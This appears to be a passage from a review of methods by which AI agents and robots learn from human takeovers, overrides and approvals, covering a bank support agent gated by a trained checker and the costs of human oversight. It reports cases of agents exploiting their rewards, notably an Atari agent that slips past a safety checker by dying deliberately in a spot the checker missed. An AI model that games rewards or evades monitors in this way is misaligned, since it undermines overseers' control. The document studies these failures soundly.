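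Res-HIL also learns from the person's actions. It starts with a policy trained on 20 demonstrations, leaves that policy unchanged and trains a second one to add corrections to the first one's actions. During a takeover, the difference between the person's action and the first policy's action becomes an example of the right correction. The table gives success rates in percent at the end of training. HIL-SERL, a widely used method, adds takeovers to ordinary reinforcement learning without treating their timing as a signal.

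| Task | Starting policy | Imitation of 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Peg, hard | 28 | 60 | 94 | 96 |
| Vent cover | 44 | 80 | 84 | 100 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 80 | 0 | 88 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 92 | 0 | 100 |

Iavorskaia and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed on the easy peg task, where the full version converged in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent takeovers. Without the imitation, it reached only 20%. Both parts helped, but imitating the person's actions mattered more, at least on a task where people know how to correct the robot.

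### When people take over

The choice of which step to penalise depends on when people take over. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with eight people who had experience controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a strong policy for each task and used its value function to judge how good each situation and action was.

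People apparently took over in response to a run of steps that was going badly, rather than a single bad action. The robot's actions were about equally good, by this measure, at the moment of a takeover and at other times. But in the steps before a takeover, the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had fallen. Under the best-fitting rule, a takeover was likely if the value had dropped by more than 0.158 over the previous nine steps, on a scale where success is worth 1.

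The rule is far from a complete account of when people take over. On new data, it predicted 61% of the takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. A rule based on the quality of single actions predicted 45%, and 11% of its predictions were right. The study's protocol also describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. If participants were told this beforehand, it would have encouraged the pattern the researchers found.

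Still, the result is a problem for RLIF, which puts its whole penalty on a step that may be no worse than any other. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise robots trained by six methods, and RLIF did not learn the tasks in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. That was a short training run, and RLIF had worked with a real person in its own robot experiments. But its large lead in simulation came when the supervisors were programs that reacted to single bad actions, as its theory assumes.

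People are also inconsistent about when they take over. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks and had two operators watch each one five times, marking when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the takeovers differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the second operator, who was less consistent, the difference was 20 to 50 frames in 39% of cases and more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds, in 13%. Watching a recording can be easier than controlling a live robot but also less engaging, so the numbers may not carry over exactly.

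A delay of this size can make Res-HIL penalise the wrong steps. Its robot takes seven actions a second, so the three steps it penalises cover about 0.4 seconds. A difference of 10 frames shifts the takeover by two or three steps, which can be enough to put the mistake outside that window, and a difference of 100 frames shifts it by 23 steps. A longer window would catch more of the real mistakes but would also penalise more good steps.

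*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) treats delay as part of how people decide when to take over. In its model, the person takes over when the robot's accumulated error passes a threshold. A patient person has a high threshold and steps in late, but one serious error can pass the threshold immediately. This model fits the finding that takeovers follow a bad run, and it implies that the whole run is to blame. *UniIntervene++* (2026) instead trains an agent to decide when to take over, and the person can still step in if needed.

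Instructions can affect timing as well. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that taking over at every small mistake slowed learning and made the robot depend on help. They wrote a procedure for their operators:

1. Complete the whole task by hand for the first three to five attempts.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, let it continue until time runs out.
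3. If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, take over on the next attempt at the point where the error begins.
4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

Under these rules, the absence of a takeover can't count as approval, because the operator deliberately lets some serious errors continue. A method like RLIF, which treats every uninterrupted step as equally acceptable, would label those errors as acceptable. The third rule should make it easier to identify which actions were at fault, since the operator already knows where the error starts and can take over there.

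### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured how good the person's actions were during takeovers. They divided the number of steps needed to reach the goal after the person's action by the number needed after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 during takeovers and 1.91 when people demonstrated the task from the start. If the best action left the robot 20 steps from the goal, a ratio of 3.16 would mean the person's action left it about 63 steps away. In 30% of takeover segments, the robot ended up further from the goal by this measure than when the person took over.

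The person's action was still better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. Some of the apparent clumsiness may be a difference in strategy. If a person grasps an object from the left but the reference policy has learned to grasp it from the right, the reference value function may underrate a good approach. *ROVE* (2026) also treats takeovers as mixed in quality, but for humanoid robots, which are harder to control remotely.

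Copying every correction is therefore risky, but ignoring them all wastes useful guidance. Zhao and colleagues copy people more closely where their actions are consistent. They train a model of what the operator tends to do in each situation and how much that varies. The robot's policy then minimises

[−Q(x, π(x)) + w(x) · (distance from the operator's usual action)²] / (1 + w(x))

where π(x) is the robot's action. The weight w(x) rises when the robot strays further from the operator's usual action than the operator's own variation would allow, and falls when it stays within that range. People picked up a decorative knot in much the same way each time, so the robot had to stay close to them. They were far less consistent when hanging it on a small hook, so there the robot could rely more on its own value function.

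On the knot task, this method reached a stable 100% success rate after an hour. HG-DAgger learned faster at first but fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered its data. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the weight at 0.5 on another task, the robot also learned quickly at first and then got worse. Consistency is only a rough guide to quality, though, since an operator can make the same mistake every time.

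### Rewarding corrections without rewarding mistakes

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their findings, treats the person's actions as suggestions worth exploring. Each step the person takes earns a small bonus on top of any task reward. The bonus makes the robot more likely to try similar actions, and the task reward then shows whether they work. As takeovers become rarer, the training data contains fewer bonuses, and the task reward becomes the main influence on what the robot learns. The method also includes a weak form of imitation.

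A bonus for takeovers can teach the robot to prefer mistakes that lead to them, the same problem Peng and colleagues ran into with their +1 reward. Suppose the robot slips, and the person then takes three steps, each with a bonus of 0.025. Assume the robot has begun to copy the person but hasn't yet learned to expect any reward for the task. With γ at 0.99, the first of the person's steps has a value of 0.025 + 0.99 × 0.025 + 0.99² × 0.025, or about 0.074. An ordinary value function passes this back to the slip, giving it a value of 0.99 × 0.074, or about 0.073. A careful step that leads to no takeover has a value of 0, so the robot learns to prefer the slip.

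Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions:

Q_task(x, y) ← task reward + γ · Q_task(next step)

Q_bonus(x, y) ← task reward + bonus + γ · Q_task(next step)

The arrow means that training moves the value on the left towards the sum on the right. The robot uses Q_bonus to choose actions, but the updates to both functions use the next step's value from Q_task, which never includes a bonus. In the example, each of the person's steps now has a value of 0.025. The slip has a value of 0 because Q_task doesn't include the bonuses that followed it.

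Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the effect in a small grid world. With a single value function, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited and the agent got stuck, whereas with two, the values rose steadily towards the goal. On simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one value function failed when the bonus was large.

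They then used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained robot policy on two tasks that need two arms. The comparison method, BC+RL, was the same except that it had no bonus.

| Task | Success, BC+RL | Success, Q-OIL | Time under human control, BC+RL | Time under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

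The bottle results come from 30 trials per method but the coffee results from only 10, so the difference on the coffee task could easily be partly luck. On three tasks with a single arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on those tasks. Q-OIL's advantage also depends on the quality of the help. When a perfect program took over in simulation, most methods did well, including HG-DAgger.

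### Allowing for inconsistent timing

GAINS keeps RLIF's penalty of −1 on the step before a takeover, adds a reward of 10 for success, and changes how the robot handles uncertainty. If a person only sometimes takes over after an action, that action can lead to quite different returns. An ordinary value function stores only their average, while GAINS learns the whole distribution, represented by 25 values from the worst likely return to the best. It also discards the highest estimates during training, because reinforcement learning tends to overestimate returns.

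The robot then considers several actions and picks the one with the best results in the lower part of the distribution. Suppose one action always returns 6, while another returns 3 or 10 with equal chance. The second has the higher average, 6.5, but in the worse half of cases it returns 3. If GAINS uses the lower half, the robot chooses the first action. This makes the robot avoid actions that might lead to a takeover or an accident, even if they often turn out well.

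Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulation. Real people decided when to take over and trained programs supplied the corrections, so the results mainly reflect how well each method handles human timing. On the hardest task, arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF, 67 more than HIL-SERL and 75 more than Sirius. On two easier tasks, AWAC, which relies mainly on imitating the programs' corrections, did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other rival methods, as expected when the corrections are reliable. On two real robot tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90% success within an hour.

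Not all of this improvement comes from modelling the inconsistency. When Zhang and colleagues removed the cautious choice of actions, success on the box task fell by 13.4%. It fell by 30.7% when they removed an adjustment that has little to do with takeovers and helps the value function learn faster from the large success reward. The learned distribution also doesn't distinguish an inconsistent operator from a risky action, because both produce a wide range of returns, so the robot avoids both.

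### Why the penalty and the bonus don't conflict

RLIF and GAINS penalise takeovers, while Q-OIL gives a bonus for them, but the penalty and the bonus apply to different steps.

| Method | Robot's steps before the takeover | Robot's replaced action | Person's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | −1 on the last step | Not used | Ordinary experience |
| Proxy value propagation | No direct label | Value of −1 | Value of +1 |
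| Res-HIL | −0.05, −0.03 and −0.018, going back | Not used | Examples to imitate |
| GAINS | −1 on the last step | Not used | Ordinary experience |
| Q-OIL | No penalty | Not used | Small bonus and weak imitation |

In the peg example, a robot can learn both that jamming the peg was bad and that the person's way of lifting it out was good. Res-HIL already combines a penalty for the robot's steps with imitation of the person's, and its results got worse when either was removed.

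The two signals can still interfere if they share a value function. With RLIF's penalty of −1, Q-OIL's bonus of 0.025 per step and γ at 0.99, the discounted bonuses outweigh the penalty if the value function predicts that they will continue for 52 steps or more. The robot then benefits from causing a long takeover again. A method that used both signals would need to keep the bonus out of the value it passes back to earlier steps, as Q-OIL does, but let the penalty through so that the robot can learn to avoid the situation sooner.

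## How did a customer support system learn from its operators' decisions?

The technology company T-Tech trained an agent for a bank's support chat on the decisions of the chat's operators. Borovkov and colleagues describe the project from the first logs to live trials, including one kind of training that made the agent worse.

The operators use software that shows the chat, the customer's products and a guided procedure for each kind of problem. The agent can take nine kinds of action in it. It can send a message, open a procedure, click a button, fill in a form in one of four ways, close the chat or transfer it to someone else. T-Tech introduced it in four stages:

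1. Operators work as usual, typically for a week, while the software logs every screen and action. A first agent learns to imitate them.
2. The agent proposes actions, and operators approve or override the important ones. This is the copilot stage.
3. A checker trained on those verdicts lets some of the agent's actions through and sends the others to an operator. A person still reviews the end of every case.
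4. The agent can finish cases alone, as long as the checker approves each important action.

A new procedure reaches the automated stages within about two weeks.

### From logs to suggestions

The agent is a language model with 7 billion parameters. After imitation training, it chose exactly the operator's action, with the right details, in 65.5% of test cases. The same model without this training scored 10.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model the team tried, scored 32.9%. Much stronger models have appeared since. The general-purpose models also worked from a short prompt that didn't spell out the bank's procedures, so the comparison mainly shows how much of the job consists of following the bank's own rules.

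A case can often be solved in more than one way, but exact matching, unlike approval, gives the agent credit only for choosing the operator's way. If the operator checked the customer's account before replying and the agent would have replied at once, the agent gets no credit even when both approaches are fine.

In the copilot stage, operators review only critical actions, meaning those that affect the customer or the company, such as sending a message or closing the chat. The agent opens screens and takes other harmless steps on its own. An operator who rejects a critical action works by hand until the next critical action, and then the agent takes over again. Reviewing only critical actions saves a lot of clicking, but it leaves the log without verdicts on the harmless steps. If the agent opens the wrong procedure and then proposes a message based on it, the log attaches the rejection to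 the message.

Over one week, operators approved 91.7% of proposed transfers, 86.7% of clicks and 84.8% of closings, but only 50.8% of messages, which give people more to disagree with than the other actions do.

### The checker and its threshold

The checker starts from the same language model as the agent. It receives the situation and the proposed action, and learns to answer with a single token that means either "accept" or "reject". The probability it gives to "accept" is its score, c(x, y), where x is the situation and y the action. The rule for critical actions is then

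carry out y if c(x, y) ≥ τ, otherwise ask an operator

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. T-Tech sets it by looking at old verdicts that the checker didn't train on. Among the actions that the checker would have let through, the share that operators accepted must exceed a target, for example 90%. In an invented set of 1,000 old proposals, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Let through by the checker | Accepted by operators among these | Share |
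|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 90% |

The team would choose 0.9 here and send the other 600 proposals to operators. During the third stage, the team adjusts the threshold using new verdicts and tracks how often operators refuse to close a case until they have repaired something.

Even if the system just meets a target of 90% per action, the chance that an operator would accept all the actions in a case that needs five critical ones is 0.9⁵, or 59%, assuming rejections are independent of each other. But a rejection often doesn't mean that the action was wrong.

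Instead of training a checker, a system can use the agent's own confidence, the probability it gives to the action it proposes, which requires no operator verdicts. Borovkov and colleagues compared the two on old decisions. The trained checker had a precision of 74.68%, against 70.84% for the agent's confidence. Precision normally means the share of approved actions that operators also accepted. Recall, the share of acceptable actions that get through, was almost the same for both, at about 73.5%.

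The verdicts improved the checker by less than 4 percentage points. The published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, don't quite match these figures, so the figures may be averages over the "accept" and "reject" answers. In that case they can't be compared directly with the 90% target. Borovkov and colleagues also don't report the precision at the threshold used in live operation, which a bank would most want to know.

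The fallback works by topic. T-Tech sorts cases into groups of similar problems and trains a separate agent and checker for each. Groups with few examples stay in the copilot stage because their checkers may be unreliable. If the warning signs for a group get worse, the system stops automating it and sends its critical actions back to operators, and T-Tech retrains both models on the operators' new verdicts. The fallback matters because operators no longer give verdicts on actions that the checker lets through. A confident mistake therefore leaves no rejection in the log, and the team has to find it through other signs, such as lower customer satisfaction.

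Borovkov and colleagues are inconsistent about which actions the agent can take without human approval. In their description of the method, critical actions include messages, and the agent carries them out whenever the checker approves. In their ethics statement, they write that sending a message requires explicit human approval. The first description seems closer to what happened, at least for some messages, because the agent finished many cases alone.

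### What the overrides taught

Operators made at least 40,000 overrides in one week of the copilot stage. T-Tech trained agents to copy the operators' replacements, mixing the overrides with ordinary logs in different proportions. It then tested each agent on ordinary cases and on 2,500 cases in which operators had rejected a suggestion.

| Logged actions | Overrides | Accuracy, ordinary cases | Accuracy, rejected cases |
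|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.25% | 14.88% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.07% | 25.72% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.52% | 25.74% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 69.77% | 21.76% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.11% | 19.96% |

Adding 40,000 overrides to 170,000 logged actions raised accuracy on rejected cases by almost 11 points and barely reduced it elsewhere. The agent matched the operator in about 640 of the 2,500 rejected cases, up from about 370. Combining the same number of overrides with only 40,000 ordinary logged actions gave worse results on both tests, so the agent apparently needs training on normal work before it can learn much from the exceptions.

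Even the best agent failed to match the operator in three out of four rejected cases. Selecting only rejected cases made the test hard, and some of the operators' replacements were a matter of taste, so a score near 100% was unrealistic.

The team also tried preference training on pairs of rejected actions and their replacements. DPO lowered an agent's accuracy on a separate test from 76.03% to 69.97%. Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant that gives more control over whether each action's own probability rises or falls, lowered the same agent's accuracy to 68.73%, so the drop probably doesn't come only from DPO's use of relative probabilities.

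Borovkov and colleagues suggest three causes. The pairs come only from situations where an operator stepped in, so training on them moves the agent away from the routine work that it mostly does. Many of the rejected actions were acceptable, but the agent learns to avoid them. The same substitution, typically a click in place of a message, recurs so often that the agent can satisfy the objective by favouring clicks in general.

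The last of these is plausible given the log. In 42% of the rejections T-Tech analysed, the agent had proposed text and the operator took a different action in the software. An agent that became less likely to write would get many of those pairs right without learning when a message is appropriate.

Imitation suffers less from these problems because it had 170,000 ordinary actions alongside the overrides and never directly trains the agent to avoid the rejected action. The extra data also means the comparison isn't quite fair to preference training, which might have done better with ordinary cases mixed in. T-Tech would prefer to have operators judge whole sequences of actions, since a step that looks odd may make sense given the next one. That would require a simulated copy of the support software in which the agent could continue after a rejection, and the team left it for later.

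### Why operators rejected suggestions

The evidence about noisy rejections comes from the 9,370 rejections mentioned earlier, which T-Tech collected over four days of the copilot stage. The team sorted them into seven groups by what the agent had proposed and what the operator did. Annotators read 100 cases from each group and noted why the operator had probably rejected the suggestion, and the team scaled the results up to the whole set.

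| Reason | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Error by the agent | 43.2% | Closes the chat too early, or ignores the customer's last question |
| Acceptable suggestion | 37.2% | Operator softens the wording, or makes an optional check first |
| Limit of the environment | 6.9% | The answer is in a photo, or requires a phone call |
| Other | 12.7% | Rare cases without a clear pattern |

The shares are estimates from about 700 cases, and the annotators had to infer the operators' motives. Still, more than a third of the rejections didn't mean that the action was bad, and no plausible correction would bring that share to zero.

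Suppose a team ignored this and gave the agent a reward of 1 for every approval and −1 for every rejection. With the approval rates above, a proposed message would earn 0.02 on average and a proposed click 0.73. If 37.2% of the rejected messages were acceptable and counted as approvals, the average for messages would rise to 0.38. The actual share may be higher, because many of the acceptable suggestions were texts that the operator only reworded. A plain penalty would teach the agent that writing to customers is barely worthwhile, largely because operators prefer their own wording.

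Rejections caused by the environment need a different response. If a customer sends a photo of a receipt and the agent can't see photos, penalizing its proposed reply doesn't give it the information in the photo. At best, the agent could learn to hand such cases to an operator, and a fixed rule would achieve that sooner.

Many of the agent's own errors may come from missing information rather than poor judgement. The team's internal estimate is that up to about 26% of all rejections may occur because the software leaves out an important message or an earlier action when it assembles and trims the agent's input. If all of these fall within the 43.2% of rejections attributed to the agent's errors, they make up as much as 60% of those errors. Penalising them would mean punishing the agent for, say, not answering a question it never received. For these errors, the log is most useful as a list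 of faults for engineers to fix.

The same noise does less harm when the verdicts train a checker than when they serve as a reward for the agent. If the checker learns that operators like to reword apologies, it gives apologies a low score and sends them to a person, which takes some time but doesn't change what the agent proposes. A reward based on the same verdicts changes the agent's behaviour in every case, including those that nobody reviews. This is a good argument for T-Tech's approach, in which the agent imitates the operators' replacements and only the checker learns from the yes-or-no verdicts.

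Borovkov and colleagues recommend graded verdicts or standard reason codes, and better training for operators in using the suggestions. They didn't analyze the approvals in the same way, so it is unknown how many bad suggestions the operators approved. Mistaken approvals would be the more dangerous error for a checker, since it would learn to let the same suggestions through without human review.

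### The live trials

In each of three trials of the complete system, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to one of two ways of working. The main measure was active time, the number of seconds an operator spends per customer, with fully automated cases counted as zero.

| Compared with | Customers per group | Days | Active time before | Active time with automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
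| Operators alone | 15,500 | 7 | 227.37 s | 139.15 s | −39% |
| Scripted chatbot plus operators | 77,000 | 32 | 124.67 s | 104.72 s | −16% |
| Same system, but a person confirms the end of each case | 17,000 | 7 | 187.66 s | 150.13 s | −20% |

Borovkov and colleagues report a 25% fall for the last comparison, including in the version published in July 2026. The 37.53 seconds saved are 25% of the new time but 20% of the old time, which is the base for the other two percentages.

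The system completed 45% of cases without an operator. If the remaining 55% had taken as long as before, average active time would have fallen to about 125 seconds, but it fell only to 139. The cases left for operators therefore seem to take longer than the old average, presumably because the system handles the easy ones. The 45% also includes cases in which the customer never answered the last message. If such a customer writes again later, that counts as a new case, so some automated cases may not have been solved.

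For the many companies that already have a scripted chatbot, the 16% is more relevant than the headline figure of 39%. The new system's other advantage over a scripted chatbot is that nobody has to write and maintain the scripts.

Quality didn't change significantly in any of the trials. Each day, trained evaluators blindly scored a random sample of 400 chats from 0 to 100, using the same form the company uses to assess its human staff. If each group had a sample of that size, a week's trial could detect a difference of roughly 1.6 points, given the spread the team assumed. This is a careful check on average quality but weaker evidence about rare, serious failures, because a few badly handled chats hardly move an average over thousands. Borovkov and colleagues don't publish the scores.

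The trials also don't show how much the overrides contributed, because they tested the logs, overrides, checker and fallback rules together, and no group used an agent trained without overrides. All the results come from one company whose data is private, so outsiders can't repeat them. The work was unusually well suited to the method because the bank's procedures are standardised, its screens have a limited set of buttons, and its operators make thousands of decisions every day. Borovkov and colleagues haven't tried the method on less regular work.

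### When operators know more than the agent

An operator's reply may depend on information the agent can't access, as with the phone call about the missing refund. Copying such replies can teach the agent to state things it can't check.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, measured how common this is in another T-Tech system, which answers questions about referral rewards. A language model split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked each against the documents and customer records available to the agent. It fully verified 74.8% of the claims. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records.

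Removing the unsupported claims didn't turn the replies into good examples. The team had a model rewrite each reply using only verified claims, then trained an agent to imitate the results. That agent addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for an agent that imitated a stronger language model.

The team therefore used the operators' replies for a reward and left the wording to the agent. The core of the reward is

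R = p(0.3 + 0.7c)

where p measures how well the evidence that the agent looked up supports its claims, and c is the share of the operator's verified claims that its answer covers. An answer with full support that covers half of the operator's points earns 0.65. One that covers everything but has support for only 60% of its claims earns 0.60, so guessing to fill the gaps doesn't pay. The full reward also includes a small bonus for looking things up, and deductions for breaking the company's rules or missing the customer's point.

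In an early comparison, an agent rewarded only for covering the operator's verified claims gave answers with unsupported or rule-breaking content 76.7% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the final agent. In a live trial with about 17,500 conversations per group, the final agent closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, up from 63.3% with the old scripted bot. Fewer customers came back within 48 hours. The trial also included improved documents and tools, so the gains can't be credited to the reward alone. The agent only looks up information and answers questions, and can't change anything in a customer's account.

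The rejection log includes reworded messages, but writing the way operators prefer evidently isn't the same as settling the customer's question. Stoianov and colleagues trained a version of the agent that earned extra reward for following the operators' standard replies. It followed them better than the final agent did in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. In live use, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent.

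### Asking operators for their reasons

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the travel company Airbnb with 40 support staff and more than 5,000 cases. For each customer message, the system shows two possible replies. The staff member picks the better one, records whether to adopt it and explains why in free text. They also mark which of the documents behind the reply were relevant and add any missing information.

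The reasons should help to separate factual mistakes from matters of taste, a distinction T-Tech's annotators had to guess at afterwards. The verdicts are still not fully reliable. Experts and a language model compared each record with the reply the staff member finally sent. The adoption decision was consistent with that reply in 77.5% of cases, the choice between two replies in 83.2%, and the judgment of which documents were relevant in 92.3%. In one kind of conflict, a staff member rejects a reply because of its formatting and then sends one formatted the same way.

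Airbnb uses the adoption decision mainly to select training data. The table shows its reply model's scores when it learned from pairs in which one reply was clearly better, and then when it learned only from those pairs where the staff member had also adopted the reply. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The citation score measures how well the documents the model cites overlap with those people chose.

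| Training data | Helpfulness | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clearly preferred replies | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clearly preferred and adopted replies | 0.718 | 0.137 |

An operator may prefer one reply to another without thinking either is good enough to send. Adding operators' approvals to their comparisons of replies reduced the gain in helpfulness but improved the citations, which had got worse with comparisons alone. Helpfulness was scored by models built to predict what staff would prefer, so the score may favour pleasant replies over accurate ones.

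Preference training helped at Airbnb but did harm at T-Tech. Several features of Airbnb's training could explain the difference. Airbnb's pairs, unlike T-Tech's, consist of two replies to the same message, so its model can't improve its score by clicking instead of writing. Half of its training set was older data, which keeps the model close to ordinary work. An automatic filter removed 34.5% of the examples before the reply model trained on them. The training method also teaches the model to imitate the better reply directly. Nobody has tested which of these features matters most.

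In the full pilot, staff preferred the retrained model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%, and the adoption rate rose by 4.5%. The pilot was short and covered only English-language support.

The notes on missing information address the problem that Stoianov and colleagues found in operators' replies, but they are less reliable when written later. Zhao and colleagues compared about 2,000 cases in which staff filled in the record either during the conversation or afterwards. The timing made almost no difference for the preference, the adoption decision or the relevance of documents. For missing information, agreement with the reviewers was 76.5% when staff noted it immediately and 63.9% when they waited. An operator who learned about a refund by phone would therefore have to write that down before replying, but could judge the agent's suggestion after answering the customer.

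## How much human time does the signal cost?

T-Tech's operators made 40,000 overrides in a week while serving customers, so the company paid little for the data beyond storage. If T-Tech also wanted verdicts on the harmless steps its agent takes alone, such as opening a screen, an operator would have to stop and judge each one solely to produce training data. A fair estimate of human time counts only the reviews added for training, including interruptions and waiting as well as reading.

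### Watching, interruptions and waiting

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports on recordings of 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. On the standard tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, the person acted for 23.9 seconds on average and the agent for 93.1. The 23.9 seconds don't include time spent watching the agent, so someone who watched throughout to catch mistakes spent all 117 seconds on the task, almost five times as long.

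An approval gate frees the reviewer from watching the agent, but it interrupts their other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research finding that after an on-screen interruption, programmers need 10–15 minutes to recover if they were fixing a bug and 30–60 minutes if they were doing architecture or security work. At those rates, a 20-second approval takes up more than 10 minutes of a programmer's time. An operator who is already in the customer's chat loses far less time.

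The agent also has to wait for an answer. Many programmers run several agents at once to fill their waiting time. The 14 interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) typically ran three, but they missed requests for input and struggled to resume work after an interruption. Long and colleagues built a tool for planning the work and showing which agents need attention. In a test with 16 programmers, it raised the rate at which they completed tickets by 63%. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, so the tool apparently helped them find requests but didn't make the requests easier to judge.

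Supervising agents can be tiring even when using them saves time overall. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most (83%) said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

Checking less often doesn't always save time, because an error found late may force the agent to redo most of the task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that schedules checks to minimise the expected total of the time spent checking and the time lost to unnoticed errors.

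In a test with 48 people, the average task took 229 seconds with scheduled checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Tasks with an early error became about 29% shorter, while those with a late error became slightly longer. People spent more time confirming results but less time searching for errors, and the agent repeated less work. Six of every seven trials contained a planted error, so the saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent. Still, for a team that wants training data, extra checks of this kind can save at least as much time as they take.

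### The Atari experiment

Much of the thinking about these costs goes back to an experiment with video games. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn a task without ever taking an action that a person considers unacceptable. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because it works by trial and error. Their procedure had three steps:

1. A new agent plays a slowed-down game. For about four hours, a person watches every frame, blocks each catastrophic action and substitutes a safe one. The agent receives a penalty for each blocked action.
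2. A checker learns from the stored frames to predict which actions the person would block.
3. The checker takes over, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome in each of three games to treat as a catastrophe. They set the checker's threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also blocked some safe actions.

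| Game | Forbidden outcome | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle nears the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | Another choice by the agent | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

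Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the checker, they learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well.

In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird that a coyote chases. Dying at the right moment makes the bird repeat part of level 1, where the agent can earn more points than on the harder level 2. An early checker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen, wait in the corner and let the coyote catch it. This position looked unlike the checker's training examples, which is presumably why the checker didn't block it.

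With this checker, the agent averaged 0.002 deaths per frame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the checker's 20,000 labelled frames and retrained it, which reduced the rate to 0.0001. Correcting old labels can evidently be a very efficient use of human time. But the agent trained for tens of millions of frames, and the final rate was still one death every 10,000 frames.

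When agents were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them, the catastrophes never stopped. In Pong, this was because an agent that had learned to avoid a mistake no longer saw examples of it and gradually forgot that it was bad. The checker therefore has to stay in place even after training appears to have succeeded.

In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours. They estimate that watching all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours, so the checker saved most of the work. Scaling up the 4 hours gives 500 hours, but the lower figure would fit if each label covered four frames, since this agent chose an action only on every fourth frame.

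### Why rejections become more expensive

Saunders and colleagues also worked out what determines the human time. It equals the seconds per label multiplied by the number of labels. Most labels are of safe actions, but the checker needs a certain number of catastrophes to learn from. If N is that number and the person sees one catastrophe in every ρ observations, the person has to label ρN observations, so

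human time = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per label. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio ρ was low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this reliably, the labelling needed to teach the checker the same simple rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

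The same thing happens at an approval gate as agents improve. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests, or about 14 reviews per rejection. If the rejection rate fell to 3%, each rejection would take about 33 reviews. The table assumes 20 seconds per review.

| Rejection rate | Reviews per rejection | Time per rejection | Time for 1,000 rejections |
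|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 67 seconds | 19 hours |
| 7% | 14 | 4.8 minutes | 79 hours |
| 3% | 33 | 11 minutes | 185 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 5,556 hours |

These figures are too low if some rejections aren't due to the agent's mistakes. At T-Tech, only 43.2% of rejections were. At that share and a 3% rejection rate, finding one real mistake would take about 77 reviews, or 26 minutes.

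When people would review the agent's proposals anyway, a falling rejection rate means a longer wait for rejections but no extra labour. A bank's support desk that reviews 3,000 proposals a day would collect 40,000 rejections in 44 days if it rejected 30% of them, but would need 444 days if it rejected 3%. By then, the agent and the bank's procedures would probably have changed.

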